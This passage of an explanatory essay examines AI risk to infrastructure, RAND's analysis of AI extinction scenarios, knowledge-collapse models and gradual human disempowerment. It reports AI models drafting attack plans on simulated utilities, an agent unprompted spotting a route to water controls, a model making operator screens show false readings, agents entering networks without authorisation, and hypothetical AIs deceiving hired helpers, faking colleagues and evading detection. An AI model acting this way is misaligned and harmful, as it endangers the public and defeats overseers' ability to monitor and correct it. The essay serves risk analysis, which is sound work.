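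Frenos, another security company, ran far more trials but used no real machinery. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that Frenos tested ten models on simulated water and electricity systems. The tests included 2,520 attempts to produce a complete attack plan. The 90 per cent in the title applies only to the three best commercial models, which produced workable plans in 89.5 to 92.9 per cent of attempts. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best non-American one succeeded in 36.2 per cent of attempts and the best American one in 5.2 per cent.

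Frenos supplied the information about the targets, and some plans left out essential steps or relied on access that the attacker would not have. Frenos said its results did not show that AI could choose a target and attack it without human direction. The gap between the models still matters because a developer can monitor a model that runs on its own servers and ban users who misuse it, as Anthropic did with the rocket workshop in Yemen, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If open-weight models catch up, monitoring and bans will offer less protection.

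Between late 2025 and early 2026, attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations, including the water utility for the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports the findings of the security firm Dragos. Claude identified one of the utility's systems as a possible route to the water controls without being specifically instructed to. AI saved the attackers time on the office network, but they tried and failed to cross the barrier between that network and the machinery, and Dragos found no sign that they had affected the water supply.

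Many operators have no such barrier. In 2026 American agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated code against Siemens industrial controllers that their owners had left exposed to the internet. ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'* quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calling this "an active threat". Vinanzi is right about the best-protected systems at nuclear plants, but his point doesn't extend to waterworks and factories whose controllers anyone can find online. People with AI can already attack such sites, though the known harm so far has been local and temporary.

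### Running a plant by hand

Once an attack has succeeded, the harm depends heavily on how fast people can restore the service. As a rough measure:

harm from an outage = people affected × time until supply returns

Attackers have the most influence over how many people are affected, while the plant's staff have the most influence over how long the disruption lasts. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Crews restored power within hours by going to the substations and operating the switches by hand, although the companies' computer systems took much longer to recover. This is the best-known example of manual skill limiting the damage from a cyberattack. The recovery required both switches that could be worked by hand and people who knew how to work them.

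Recovery also depends on having enough skilled staff when many sites fail together. Suppose an attack stops 12 plants and one crew needs four days to restore each, about the time staff took at the British generator. Twelve crews would restore all the plants in four days, while three crews would need 16. If a company had cut its crews because automation made them seem unnecessary, the same attack could cause a dangerously long outage instead of a short one.

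Even skilled staff need replacement parts to repair broken equipment. Engineers at the Israeli food producer spent most of a week on the refrigeration system because the new compressors did not match the old ones and they had to rework the rest of the system to fit. They needed both spare parts and detailed knowledge of the system. If the attack had destroyed large transformers or turbines, replacements could have taken far longer to arrive, however skilled the staff were.

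In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and ASD's ACSC (the American and Australian cyber security agencies), published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It warns that heavy reliance on AI "may cause OT personnel to lose manual skills" they would need during an outage. It also warns that operators may miss safety-critical information if the AI misses it, which is closer to automation bias than to deskilling.

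The warning is plausible, and Bainbridge made much the same argument about process plants in 1983. But the agencies do not support it with measurements of operators at any plant before and after they began using AI. Pilots' loss of practice suggests what might happen, but plant operators' work is different enough that researchers need to test the effect on them directly.

AI may also have had little chance to cause such losses so far. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that companies typically use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in their business systems. They tend to use narrower predictive models closer to the machinery, for example to spot a machine that may soon fail. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions there. If operators have already lost manual skill, decades of ordinary automation are a more likely cause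 than chatbots.

The agencies recommend training staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings and their own senses. This would also help against attackers. In the Booz Allen test, a model found that it could send commands to controllers while making "the operator screens lie". An operator who relied only on the screens would have no reason to act, but one who knew how a healthy pump sounds might notice a problem. Casner's pilots showed with the faulty altimeter that having other evidence is not enough, so people have to practise using it.

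The security firm SentinelLabs found sabotage software, with parts dating from 2005, that secretly altered the results of engineering simulations, according to Help Net Security. An engineer who could estimate the right answer independently would have had a better chance of noticing the false results. People who have stopped making such estimates may be easier to deceive, although nobody has measured that in this setting.

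A company can also lose its manual fallback without anyone losing a skill. Dias and colleagues report that designers intend some small reactors to run with no staff on site. If an attack cuts off the remote control room, passive safety features may keep such a reactor from overheating, but someone who knows how to run it would have to travel there before it could be restarted and its power supply restored.

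## What an AI would need to cause human extinction

Even a very successful attack on power stations would leave nearly everyone alive. Extinction is far harder to cause, because it means that no humans survive anywhere. "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2025) examines whether an AI could cause it. The paper comes from the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its Cold War work on preventing nuclear catastrophe.

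Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started out sceptical. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this by working through the most promising scenarios in detail. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A collapse of society with survivors did not count as extinction.

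Researchers cannot settle this by experiment. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that nobody should test whether AI can cause extinction unless they are already confident that it can't, and that even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI. Many people in the industry instead quote a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that there is no scientific way to determine these odds, and that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. Vermeer's team doubted that such guesses helped policymakers, so it looked for the physical steps an AI would have to complete.

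That was useful, because writers on AI risk often skip those steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to focus more on preventing or aligning a superintelligence than on concrete scenarios. But RAND's method could only refute the hypothesis, by finding one convincing scenario. It could not prove the hypothesis, because there might always be another scenario that nobody had thought of.

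### Warheads, pathogens and greenhouse gases

The first scenario was nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways AI might start one. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive decision-makers with propaganda or false technical data, or it could take control of poorly protected launch systems. RAND found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Vermeer argues that exploding all the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too scattered. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

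As in the Chinese ship case, the weapons and trained crews already exist, but the limited number of warheads prevents extinction. Vinanzi has a different obstacle in mind. A nuclear war that killed billions would still be a catastrophe.

A pandemic came closer. The number of survivors depends on how many people the disease reaches as well as how deadly it is:

survivors = population × [(1 − share infected) + share infected × (1 − death rate)]

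If a pathogen infected all 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99 per cent of them, about 820,000 would survive. Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. His team judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100 per cent, so the main difficulty would be infecting everyone. If every infected person died but one person in a thousand escaped infection, 8.2 million would still be alive. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, no more than about one person in 1.6 million could escape infection.

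People would isolate themselves once they saw others dying, and some communities are isolated already. An AI would therefore have to find the survivors and kill them by other means while the power stations and networks it ran on were failing for lack of staff. RAND could not determine whether this was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out.

Forecasters also expect most engineered pandemics to fall short of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses predictions from a forecasting tournament to estimate the chance that a pandemic caused by a genetically engineered pathogen would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. The predictions of superforecasters, who have a record of unusual accuracy, imply a 0.2 per cent chance, and those of specialists imply 3.9 per cent. The roughly twentyfold difference shows how little evidence the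 two groups had, and neither figure is specific to an AI that hunts down survivors.

The third scenario, deliberate global warming, was the strongest challenge to RAND's hypothesis. Vermeer says carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move as far as the poles. However, industry can make other gases that trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. He estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make every year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. According to The Sociable, the RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat" that could falsify its hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would help cause it.

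The comparison with plastic shows that industry could make this quantity, but also that the project would be hard to hide, because making that much plastic takes a worldwide industry. Three hundred megatons would fill 12 million road tankers carrying 25 tonnes each. The manufacturers would need raw materials, factories and storage on a similar scale, and they would have to hide the purpose of the gases from international monitors.

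RAND also considered combinations of methods, which reduce what each one has to achieve. A pathogen would not have to be quite so deadly if nuclear weapons then destroyed the remaining population centres, and a small surviving population could die out in a later natural disaster. However, combining methods also gives people more preparations to discover.

### RAND's four requirements

From these scenarios, RAND drew up four things that an AI would need:

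1. the objective of causing human extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or missile launchers
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
4. the ability to keep working without human maintainers.

Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of the four. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that had them all, perhaps unintentionally. When he says that extinction could not happen by accident, he means that an AI would have to pursue it on purpose, even if nobody had meant to build such an AI.

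The objective could also come from a person who misuses AI, a danger that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses. A few people in history have wanted to kill as many others as they could. Whether an AI needs such an objective depends on the scenario. The three threats RAND studied work like weapons, but the unsurvivable Earth in Critch and Krueger's top tier of risk could be a side effect of industrial activity that nobody can stop, so an indifferent system could cause it.

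The fourth requirement, surviving without human maintainers, is the hardest to meet at present because people supply the electricity, cooling and replacement parts that computers need. This requirement seems to matter less in the warming scenario, because the gases would keep heating the planet long after the computers had stopped. The Sociable's list of minimum requirements for that scenario includes large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the objective of causing extinction, but not survival without maintainers. The claim that an AI would need all four capabilities is therefore stronger for a pandemic than for warming.

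In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects to RAND's whole approach. It says RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods, and that people cannot predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. A reader replied beneath the article that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should begin by describing one that RAND had missed. The Observatory is right that RAND's three scenarios do not cover every possibility, but the reader is also right to ask for a specific example, because an appeal to unimaginable plans cannot be tested and assumes that no physical obstacle matters.

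### Dependence on miners, engineers and electricians

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made the most direct case that AI's dependence on people protects us. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay in Noema magazine, they reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They say species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting them or changing the environment. They argue that none of these applies to AI today, because people provide its energy, materials and chips, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people control how much it affects the climate.

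For an AI to manage without humans, machines would have to take over mining, shipping, power generation, chip manufacturing, data centre construction, internet cable laying and the logistics that connect them. Until then, Richards and colleagues argue, a superintelligent AI would presumably see that it needed people and try to preserve them. They expect full automation of the economy to take a long time, and they describe each major step towards it as a checkpoint at which people could intervene.

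The argument contains two separate claims. The first is that an AI that has the goal of continuing to run has a reason not to kill the people who maintain it. The second is that an AI that killed them would stop working before it could kill everyone else. The second claim is more reliable because it also applies to an AI without that goal, such as a badly designed system or one whose makers did not care whether it survived.

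Neither claim rules out the loss of people's freedom or of most people's lives. An AI that needed electricians would have a reason to keep some of them alive, possibly on terms they would not choose, but that need would not give it a reason to keep all eight billion people alive. Richards and colleagues accept that flawed AI could be involved in millions of deaths, for example if a government connected it to nuclear weapons. They object to treating extinction by a rogue superintelligence as a global priority.

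One of their examples is the Late Devonian period, when the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of species died out. They use it to show that intelligence does not decide who survives. But it also complicates their case, because it shows that something with no intelligence or goal can destroy more intelligent life by changing the conditions it lives in, although plants took a very long time to do it.

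In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology disputes the assumption that superior intelligence would bring unlimited physical power. He also regards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, as an illusion that distracts governments from more practical questions about digital technology. His point about power doesn't depend on that broader view, because someone who expects such a system can still ask how it would obtain physical materials such as steel.

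Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay from about 2022, excludes the inventions that make many disaster stories sound like science fiction, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, an AI that rapidly redesigns itself and superhuman powers of manipulation. Its hypothetical AI can do any mental task a person can, about 100 times faster, with an excellent memory and better planning. The essay also assumes that every safety measure has failed and that someone has told the AI to make Earth uninhabitable.

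Such a system would still need cooperative people or many general-purpose robots. Nintil doubts that anyone can develop excellent robots without trial and error and on-site experts. It also argues that an AI would not begin with a deadly pandemic, since the AI would need people to acquire physical resources. A pandemic would become an option only after the AI had a base that could run without people.

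The essay nevertheless concludes that AI risk is real and that every argument for dismissing it completely is flawed. In one of its scenarios, the AI uses a stolen identity to register a company and pretends to be a reclusive engineer with an inheritance. It hires a chief of staff to attend meetings, orders parts, and sets up a robot factory. It also invents colleagues on the office chat system so that real employees don't wonder how so few people get so much done. Physical limits shape and slow this plan, but they don't obviously defeat it.

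### Paid, persuaded or deceived

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that an AI would not need robots to seize control. In Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book *The Precipice*, he notes that history's most destructive people, such as Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, relied on words rather than physical strength to get millions of others to fight for them. He argues that an AI could do the same if it could tempt or force people to do its physical work. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. If that would be worrying, he says, so is a large number of AIs without bodies.

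People do paid work every day for clients they have never met, which supports Ord's view. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire such workers. Richards and colleagues anticipated the objection and answered that the best defence is to deal with the manipulation that already happens, as companies do when they train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. That advice is sensible, but it implies that the physical barrier depends partly on how easily people can be fooled.

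The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem. As Nintil observes, Hitler drew on an anger that many Germans already felt after the First World War, and he could not have persuaded them, however eloquently, that making paperclips mattered more than anything else. Few people would knowingly help to kill everyone, themselves included. An AI would have to recruit helpers who misunderstood what they were doing, and the more helpers it had, the harder it would be to hide the plan from them.

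If each helper independently had a 1 per cent chance of realising what was going on and raising the alarm, a plan that needed 10 people would stay secret about 90 per cent of the time. With 100 people the figure would fall to 37 per cent, and with 300 to about 5 per cent. The real chances are unknown, and an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. But because secrecy is harder with more helpers, deceiving them is a much more plausible way to carry out the pathogen scenario, which might need a small team, than to produce hundreds of megatons of gas.

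The helpers also have to be skilled. In the Boston laboratory trial, very few novices with AI advice completed the core sequence of tasks. An AI would therefore have to either deceive trained specialists, who are the most likely to recognise a suspicious request, or split the work into parts that each looked harmless.

### From a computer network to a machine

In 2026, AI agents entered organisations' computer systems without authorisation. These incidents make it harder to argue that software only does what a person has asked it to do. They also show that an agent without a body can do real damage to organisations that never agreed to take part in a test.

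Access to a network falls well short of meeting RAND's second requirement. An intruder who reaches the control systems beyond the office computers can still make the machinery do only what it was built to do. Bad commands might wreck a refrigeration plant, but they could not make it produce a pathogen. Production is also harder than sabotage because it has to continue for months. Throughout that time, somebody must deliver raw materials, clear blockages and replace worn parts, and the plant's owners must either fail to notice or choose not to switch it off. Air gaps are another barrier at the best-protected sites.

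Digital access could be more useful for influencing people. An agent inside a company's network might find money, stolen identities and internal messages that it could imitate. It could then send an ordinary-looking purchase order or work instruction, and employees would do the physical work as part of their normal jobs. The incidents of 2026 are therefore more relevant to RAND's third requirement, deception, than to its second, but they do not show that an AI could keep employees doing harmful work for months.

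### Control without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory's strongest criticism is that RAND should have asked what an AI would need to take control, rather than what it would need to kill everyone. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01 per cent of the country's roughly 9 million inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI had taken control, it could bring about extinction later by any method and at any speed.

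The percentage is a misleading measure of what a takeover requires. German troops had invaded four days before the bombing, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that could clearly keep fighting. To make an equally credible threat, an AI would need its own soldiers or robots, or a government that obeyed it. The Dutch regained their freedom in 1945 because armies from elsewhere could help them. If an AI controlled every major country, nobody outside would be left to help. A takeover might therefore be harder to achieve than the example implies, and also harder to reverse.

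The broader criticism is right, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence, and states that evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Likewise, showing that extinction is very difficult to cause does not show that the other two are. In RAND's study, a pandemic that left 8 million survivors would not count as extinction, and neither would a nuclear war that left a few hundred million.

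RAND's findings therefore support only part of Vinanzi's position. They give good reason to think that killing everyone would be extremely hard, but they do not justify dismissing the danger, since the team could not rule out the pathogen scenario and thought the warming scenario was physically possible. They provide even less evidence about whether enfeeblement is more likely than a physical catastrophe that leaves survivors.

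### How long the constraint might hold

Physical limits on AI will weaken at different speeds for different kinds of work. They are already weak for small jobs that a paid or deceived person can do, but still very strong for running an industrial economy without people, because no country has mines, power stations, chip factories and transport that can all operate and repair themselves. If enough people died today, the computers AI runs on would soon stop too. This conclusion does not depend on forecasts of how intelligent AI will become.

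The forecasts of how long this will last are much less certain. In 2023 Richards and colleagues thought full automation unlikely "for the foreseeable future". They reasoned that robotics would continue to lag behind AI because software, unlike machines, can be copied almost instantly. They offered no measurements, and their reasoning covers only part of the problem, because a robot's control program is also software. Once one robot can repair a pump, its makers can copy the skill to every robot of the same design, after which the limit is how fast factories can build more robots.

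That limit might last for years, but not necessarily for generations. If the world had a million capable general-purpose robots and the number doubled every year, it would have about a billion after ten years. Shortages of metals, motors or electricity could slow that growth considerably. Nobody yet knows when the first million such robots will exist, and the Nintil essay's argument about trial and error suggests that reaching that number could be the slowest part.

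The checkpoints that Richards and colleagues describe will help only if people recognise them and are willing to stop. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs, and adds that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Commercial incentives are another difficulty. A mine that runs without miners looks like a good investment to its owner and a safety improvement to its regulator, and neither has much reason to see it as a step towards an economy that no longer needs people.

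On present evidence, an AI's need for human maintainers will probably remain a serious obstacle to complete extinction for at least several more years, and perhaps for decades. Operators of power stations, data centres, chip factories and mines could provide better evidence by recording how long these essential facilities can run with nobody on site, and which repairs still require people. A steady rise from days to months across all of them would be a clear sign that the obstacle was disappearing.

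## How lost skills could become lost control

An AI that depends on human electricians would struggle to kill everyone, but people might lose control of their societies long before machines could operate without human workers. Most of the evidence on enfeeblement concerns individuals, such as a pilot who misses a heading or a pupil who does badly in an exam without a chatbot. A society can cope with many people losing skills if it keeps good textbooks, enough capable experts and a government that answers to its citizens. Lost skills would have to damage some of these safeguards before they led to a catastrophe.

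### A model of knowledge collapse

The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that reliance on AI could destroy shared knowledge under certain assumptions. It has not yet been peer-reviewed. Yet within days, according to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), people on social media were claiming that the model guaranteed the destruction of human knowledge.

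In the model, general knowledge is useful to everyone, and specific knowledge concerns one person's situation. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, gives investing as an example. An investor needs general knowledge of how shares differ from government bonds, and specific knowledge of how much risk she can tolerate and when she will need the money. People usually learn both kinds at once, and some of the general knowledge reaches others. For example, a programmer who fixes a rare bug gets her own program working, and anyone can learn from the explanation she posts online.

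In the model, each person has to answer a general question and a specific one. "Precision" measures how accurately they know each answer, and G is the probability that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to be useful. The precision of someone's specific knowledge is:

Y = y₀ + a·e + τ

Here y₀ is what they know at the start, e is their effort, a is how much that effort teaches them about their own case, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice. If X is the precision of the general knowledge that the community shares, then in the simplest version of the model:

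payoff = G(X) × G(Y) − e^α ÷ α

The last term is the cost of effort, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that cost rises. Because the model multiplies the two probabilities, a perfect answer to the specific question is worthless to someone who has the general one wrong. People increase their effort until a little more would cost them as much as they gain from it:

a × G(X) × g(Y) = e^(α−1)

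where g(Y) is the benefit of slightly more precision, which shrinks as Y grows. Good advice from an AI raises Y, so people make less effort. Their effort also determines how much general knowledge the next generation inherits:

1 ÷ X(next) = 1 ÷ (X + b·e) + d

In this equation, b is how well the community pools what its members learn, and d is how fast a changing world makes old knowledge obsolete. The collapse comes from a feedback loop. Accurate AI reduces the effort people put into learning, so the stock of general knowledge shrinks. A smaller stock makes specific knowledge less useful, which reduces effort again. Nobody has a personal reason to stop this, because people ignore what their learning does for others, and so b does not appear in the condition that determines their effort.

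The loop can end in collapse only if people respond strongly to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this response by the elasticity of effort, 1 ÷ (α−1). If it is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the stock of general knowledge gradually, with no tipping point, but if it is above 4, the stock falls to zero from any starting level once AI passes a certain accuracy. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that people cut their effort by about a third when the return on extra effort falls by 10 per cent.

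The table is an illustration, calculated from these equations with invented values (α = 1.2, which gives an elasticity of 5, y₀ = 0.5, a = 4, b = 25 and d = 0.1). It shows where a society with plenty of general knowledge would end up in the long run:

| AI precision (τ) | Effort compared with no AI | Specific question right | General question right | Both right | Payoff after cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
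| 0 (no AI) | 100% | 74% | 97% | 72% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 76% | 95% | 73% | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 14% | 80% | 87% | 69% | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

AI improves people's answers to the specific question at every step. People are best off in the third row, where they get slightly fewer decisions right than without AI but save most of the effort. In the next row, general knowledge disappears and the AI's excellent advice becomes useless. Someone who measured only how well AI answered people's own questions would see steady progress throughout.

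The best level of accuracy can also be close to the level that causes collapse. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, when a society is extremely good at pooling knowledge, the best level approaches 1 ÷ α of the collapse level. A tipping point requires α to be below 1.25, so the best level would be more than four-fifths of the collapse level.

### The assumptions behind the collapse

The result depends heavily on how much people reduce their effort, which Kallel and El Louadi point out the paper does not estimate. Professional rules can keep effort up even when AI makes it less rewarding. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves give the example of medicine, where doctors must train for a minimum number of years. A collapse would be most dangerous in the professions that prevent catastrophes, but it seems least likely there because many of the people in them work under similar rules.

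Another assumption is that specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge. This is reasonable for a doctor who records a patient's symptoms but does not understand the disease. It is less reasonable when an AI gives a complete instruction, such as which tablet to take, and the patient benefits without understanding the disease. The AI would still need accurate general knowledge from somewhere, but the person using it might not.

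In the basic model, only people produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that makes its own discoveries, an assumption that is most realistic where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal mathematical proofs. The stock of general knowledge then never falls to zero, although more accurate AI advice still lowers it. They also let AI pool human knowledge better, and find that the stock still vanishes as AI becomes extremely accurate, unless the pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost human effort.

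The model also closely links learning about one's own case to learning things that help others. A weaker link makes collapse less likely. In one extension, the contribution to general knowledge is proportional to e^β, and a tipping point requires an elasticity above 4 ÷ β, or above 8 if β is 0.5.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make a single choice about effort, and that the generations never overlap. In reality, people differ, and older people teach younger ones. A group that kept learning and teaching regardless of AI would enter the equations in the same place as the AI's own discoveries and would keep the stock above zero, though possibly far below its present level.

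Some evidence suggests that people are contributing less to shared knowledge. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Kallel and El Louadi warn that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. People may also be using the time they save to solve harder problems and share what they learn. Kallel and El Louadi write that the central mechanism would fail if this turned out to be common. The fall in questions also does not show that programmers know less.

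The model also doesn't measure deskilling, because its people never lose the ability to learn. They stop because learning is no longer worth the effort, and they would start again if the AI disappeared and enough general knowledge remained. Stone Center describes a policy based on this, in which a temporary moratorium on AI advice would rebuild the stock of general knowledge, and then a permanent cap would limit the advice's accuracy. If the stock has fallen too far, even a complete ban cannot revive it, because learning has become too unrewarding. With the invented values in the table, that threshold is so close to zero that a ban would almost always start a recovery, but other values would put it higher.

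A cap would be difficult to enforce, and regulators would have to measure a tipping point that nobody has located. Better pooling of human knowledge is a safer policy because it always helps in Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model. The design of the pooling system matters, though, because *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds in a separate model that replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes people's long-run beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

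### Institutions that no longer need people

People could lose control even if they kept all their knowledge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas, ARCHES co-author David Krueger and colleagues, argues that states and companies serve people partly because these institutions need them. People influence institutions openly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions cannot work without them. The paper suggests that this second kind of influence may matter more.

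In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Companies therefore have to hire people and make things people want. If AI did most of the work, a smaller share of income would go to workers, and they would have less influence over what the economy produced. AI systems might eventually make many of the purchases as well.

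Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, so they have a reason to educate them and keep them productive. They also need soldiers, police officers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order. Even a dictator has to keep the security forces loyal. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove that check, and might let a government stop a protest before it grew.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens' taxes, and so can be less responsive to the public. The comparison is useful but does not show that the outcome is inevitable, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Being needed protects people mainly when they are free to withhold their work. Slave owners needed their slaves and still mistreated them.

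All of this could happen without any AI seeking power. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to a faster competitor, and a government that does so may fall behind its rivals. Employers and workers may also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which would make replacement more likely. This is one way the loss of power could cause enfeeblement, whereas in most accounts enfeeblement causes the loss of power.

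Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a healthy institution would correct a failing one. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem but make the political one more dangerous, because people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

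In a mild version, people might stay rich while their share of economic power shrinks towards nothing. In a severe version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford to live. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses and then leaves people unable to pay for basic needs. In 2024 Andrew Critch, the other author of ARCHES, estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result. His estimate is a personal judgement, and it assumes that machines could sustain an economy without people, which they are far from being able to do.

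*Gradual Disempowerment* does not estimate how likely these outcomes are or how much automation would cause them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while institutions still needed large numbers of people, those people would keep much of their influence.

### Losing power with skills intact

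A soldier who disobeys an order to fire on a crowd can stop a massacre. If the government replaces her with an autonomous weapon, she keeps her skills and conscience but can no longer use them to protect anyone. Programmers, judges and tax officials could lose their influence the same way while remaining excellent at their jobs.

People can also lose skills without losing control. The vast majority of people in rich countries cannot weave cloth or grow enough food to live on, but they can still vote out a government and buy from another shop. A population that needed AI to write letters and do arithmetic might be worse off, but it would not have lost control of its future if its votes and money still counted. Tests of unaided ability therefore cannot substitute for measures of economic or political influence, or vice versa.

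Enfeeblement may do more to make a loss of control permanent than to cause it, because skills matter most when people try to take power back. Workers who threaten to withdraw from a system have some leverage if it depends on them. Citizens who want to switch off an AI that runs their water or electricity need people who can run the service without it, or they will lose the service too.

### Other routes to a loss of control or a disaster

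In the account Critch and Krueger give in ARCHES, people keep power rather than transferring it to AI, but their judgement is weaker and they mismanage dangerous technologies they inherited. The false report about the Chinese ship is a small example of what this might look like. Such mismanagement is the shortest route from enfeeblement to mass death, since it needs neither robots nor an economy that runs itself. But it depends on a decline among the few officials and engineers who handle these technologies, and nobody has measured such a decline. The trouble with Fogbank shows that the nuclear weapons industry can lose important know-how, though in that case the result was a delay.

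In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Joshua Krook imagines a superintelligent AI that acts in people's best interests. He argues that people would still lose their autonomy, the capacity to direct their own lives. As AI began to make better choices about work, money and relationships, people would have less reason to choose for themselves. He compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who cannot manage their own affairs.

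His argument rests on four assumptions:

1. People have free will and autonomy, and nothing could compensate for losing them.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more decisions until it becomes illogical to make their own and get worse results.
4. Institutions will then come to prefer AI's decisions and resist human ones.

The third assumption is the weakest because it treats a decision as a problem with a best answer that somebody else could find. This may be true of choosing a mortgage, but many people want to choose their own partner or career even if an adviser might do better, because making the choice is part of what they value. The first assumption makes the outcome existential even if everyone is content, but only for people who share Krook's view of what matters in life.

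A court can end a conservatorship, as one in Los Angeles did for the singer Britney Spears in 2021. In Krook's scenario, humanity's conservatorship would be permanent only if no court, parliament or other body could end it. His fourth assumption suggests this could happen, but institutions that usually prefer AI's decisions might still let people overrule them.

Andrea Miotti's warning is about infrastructure. If a power company gives an autonomous system control of its grid, the system does not have to get past the air gap or deceive the staff. This is a serious weakness in Vinanzi's argument about physical obstacles, which protect a plant from intruders but not from a system that its managers have installed. The danger is still mostly in the future. Government cyber security agencies advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in industrial plants, and power companies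 still need people to repair the equipment. But each successful use of automation would make it easier to justify cutting the staff who could take over from it.

### When a loss of control is permanent

Several of these scenarios describe a bad situation and then call it irreversible, which needs a separate argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 paper by Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control does not meet this test.

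The Sienickis use "meaningful influence" to mean that people can, through their institutions, shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates. This doesn't require people to supervise every action or understand every machine. A government that relies on AI for every tax calculation still has meaningful influence if it can change the tax system or replace the supplier.

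They also distinguish how much influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it permanently. A country under military occupation has little influence but may regain it within a few years. People in another country might still make most decisions while dismantling everything they would need to reverse course later. A survey of present conditions would make the second country look safer than it is.

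The paper divides the total risk into two parts:

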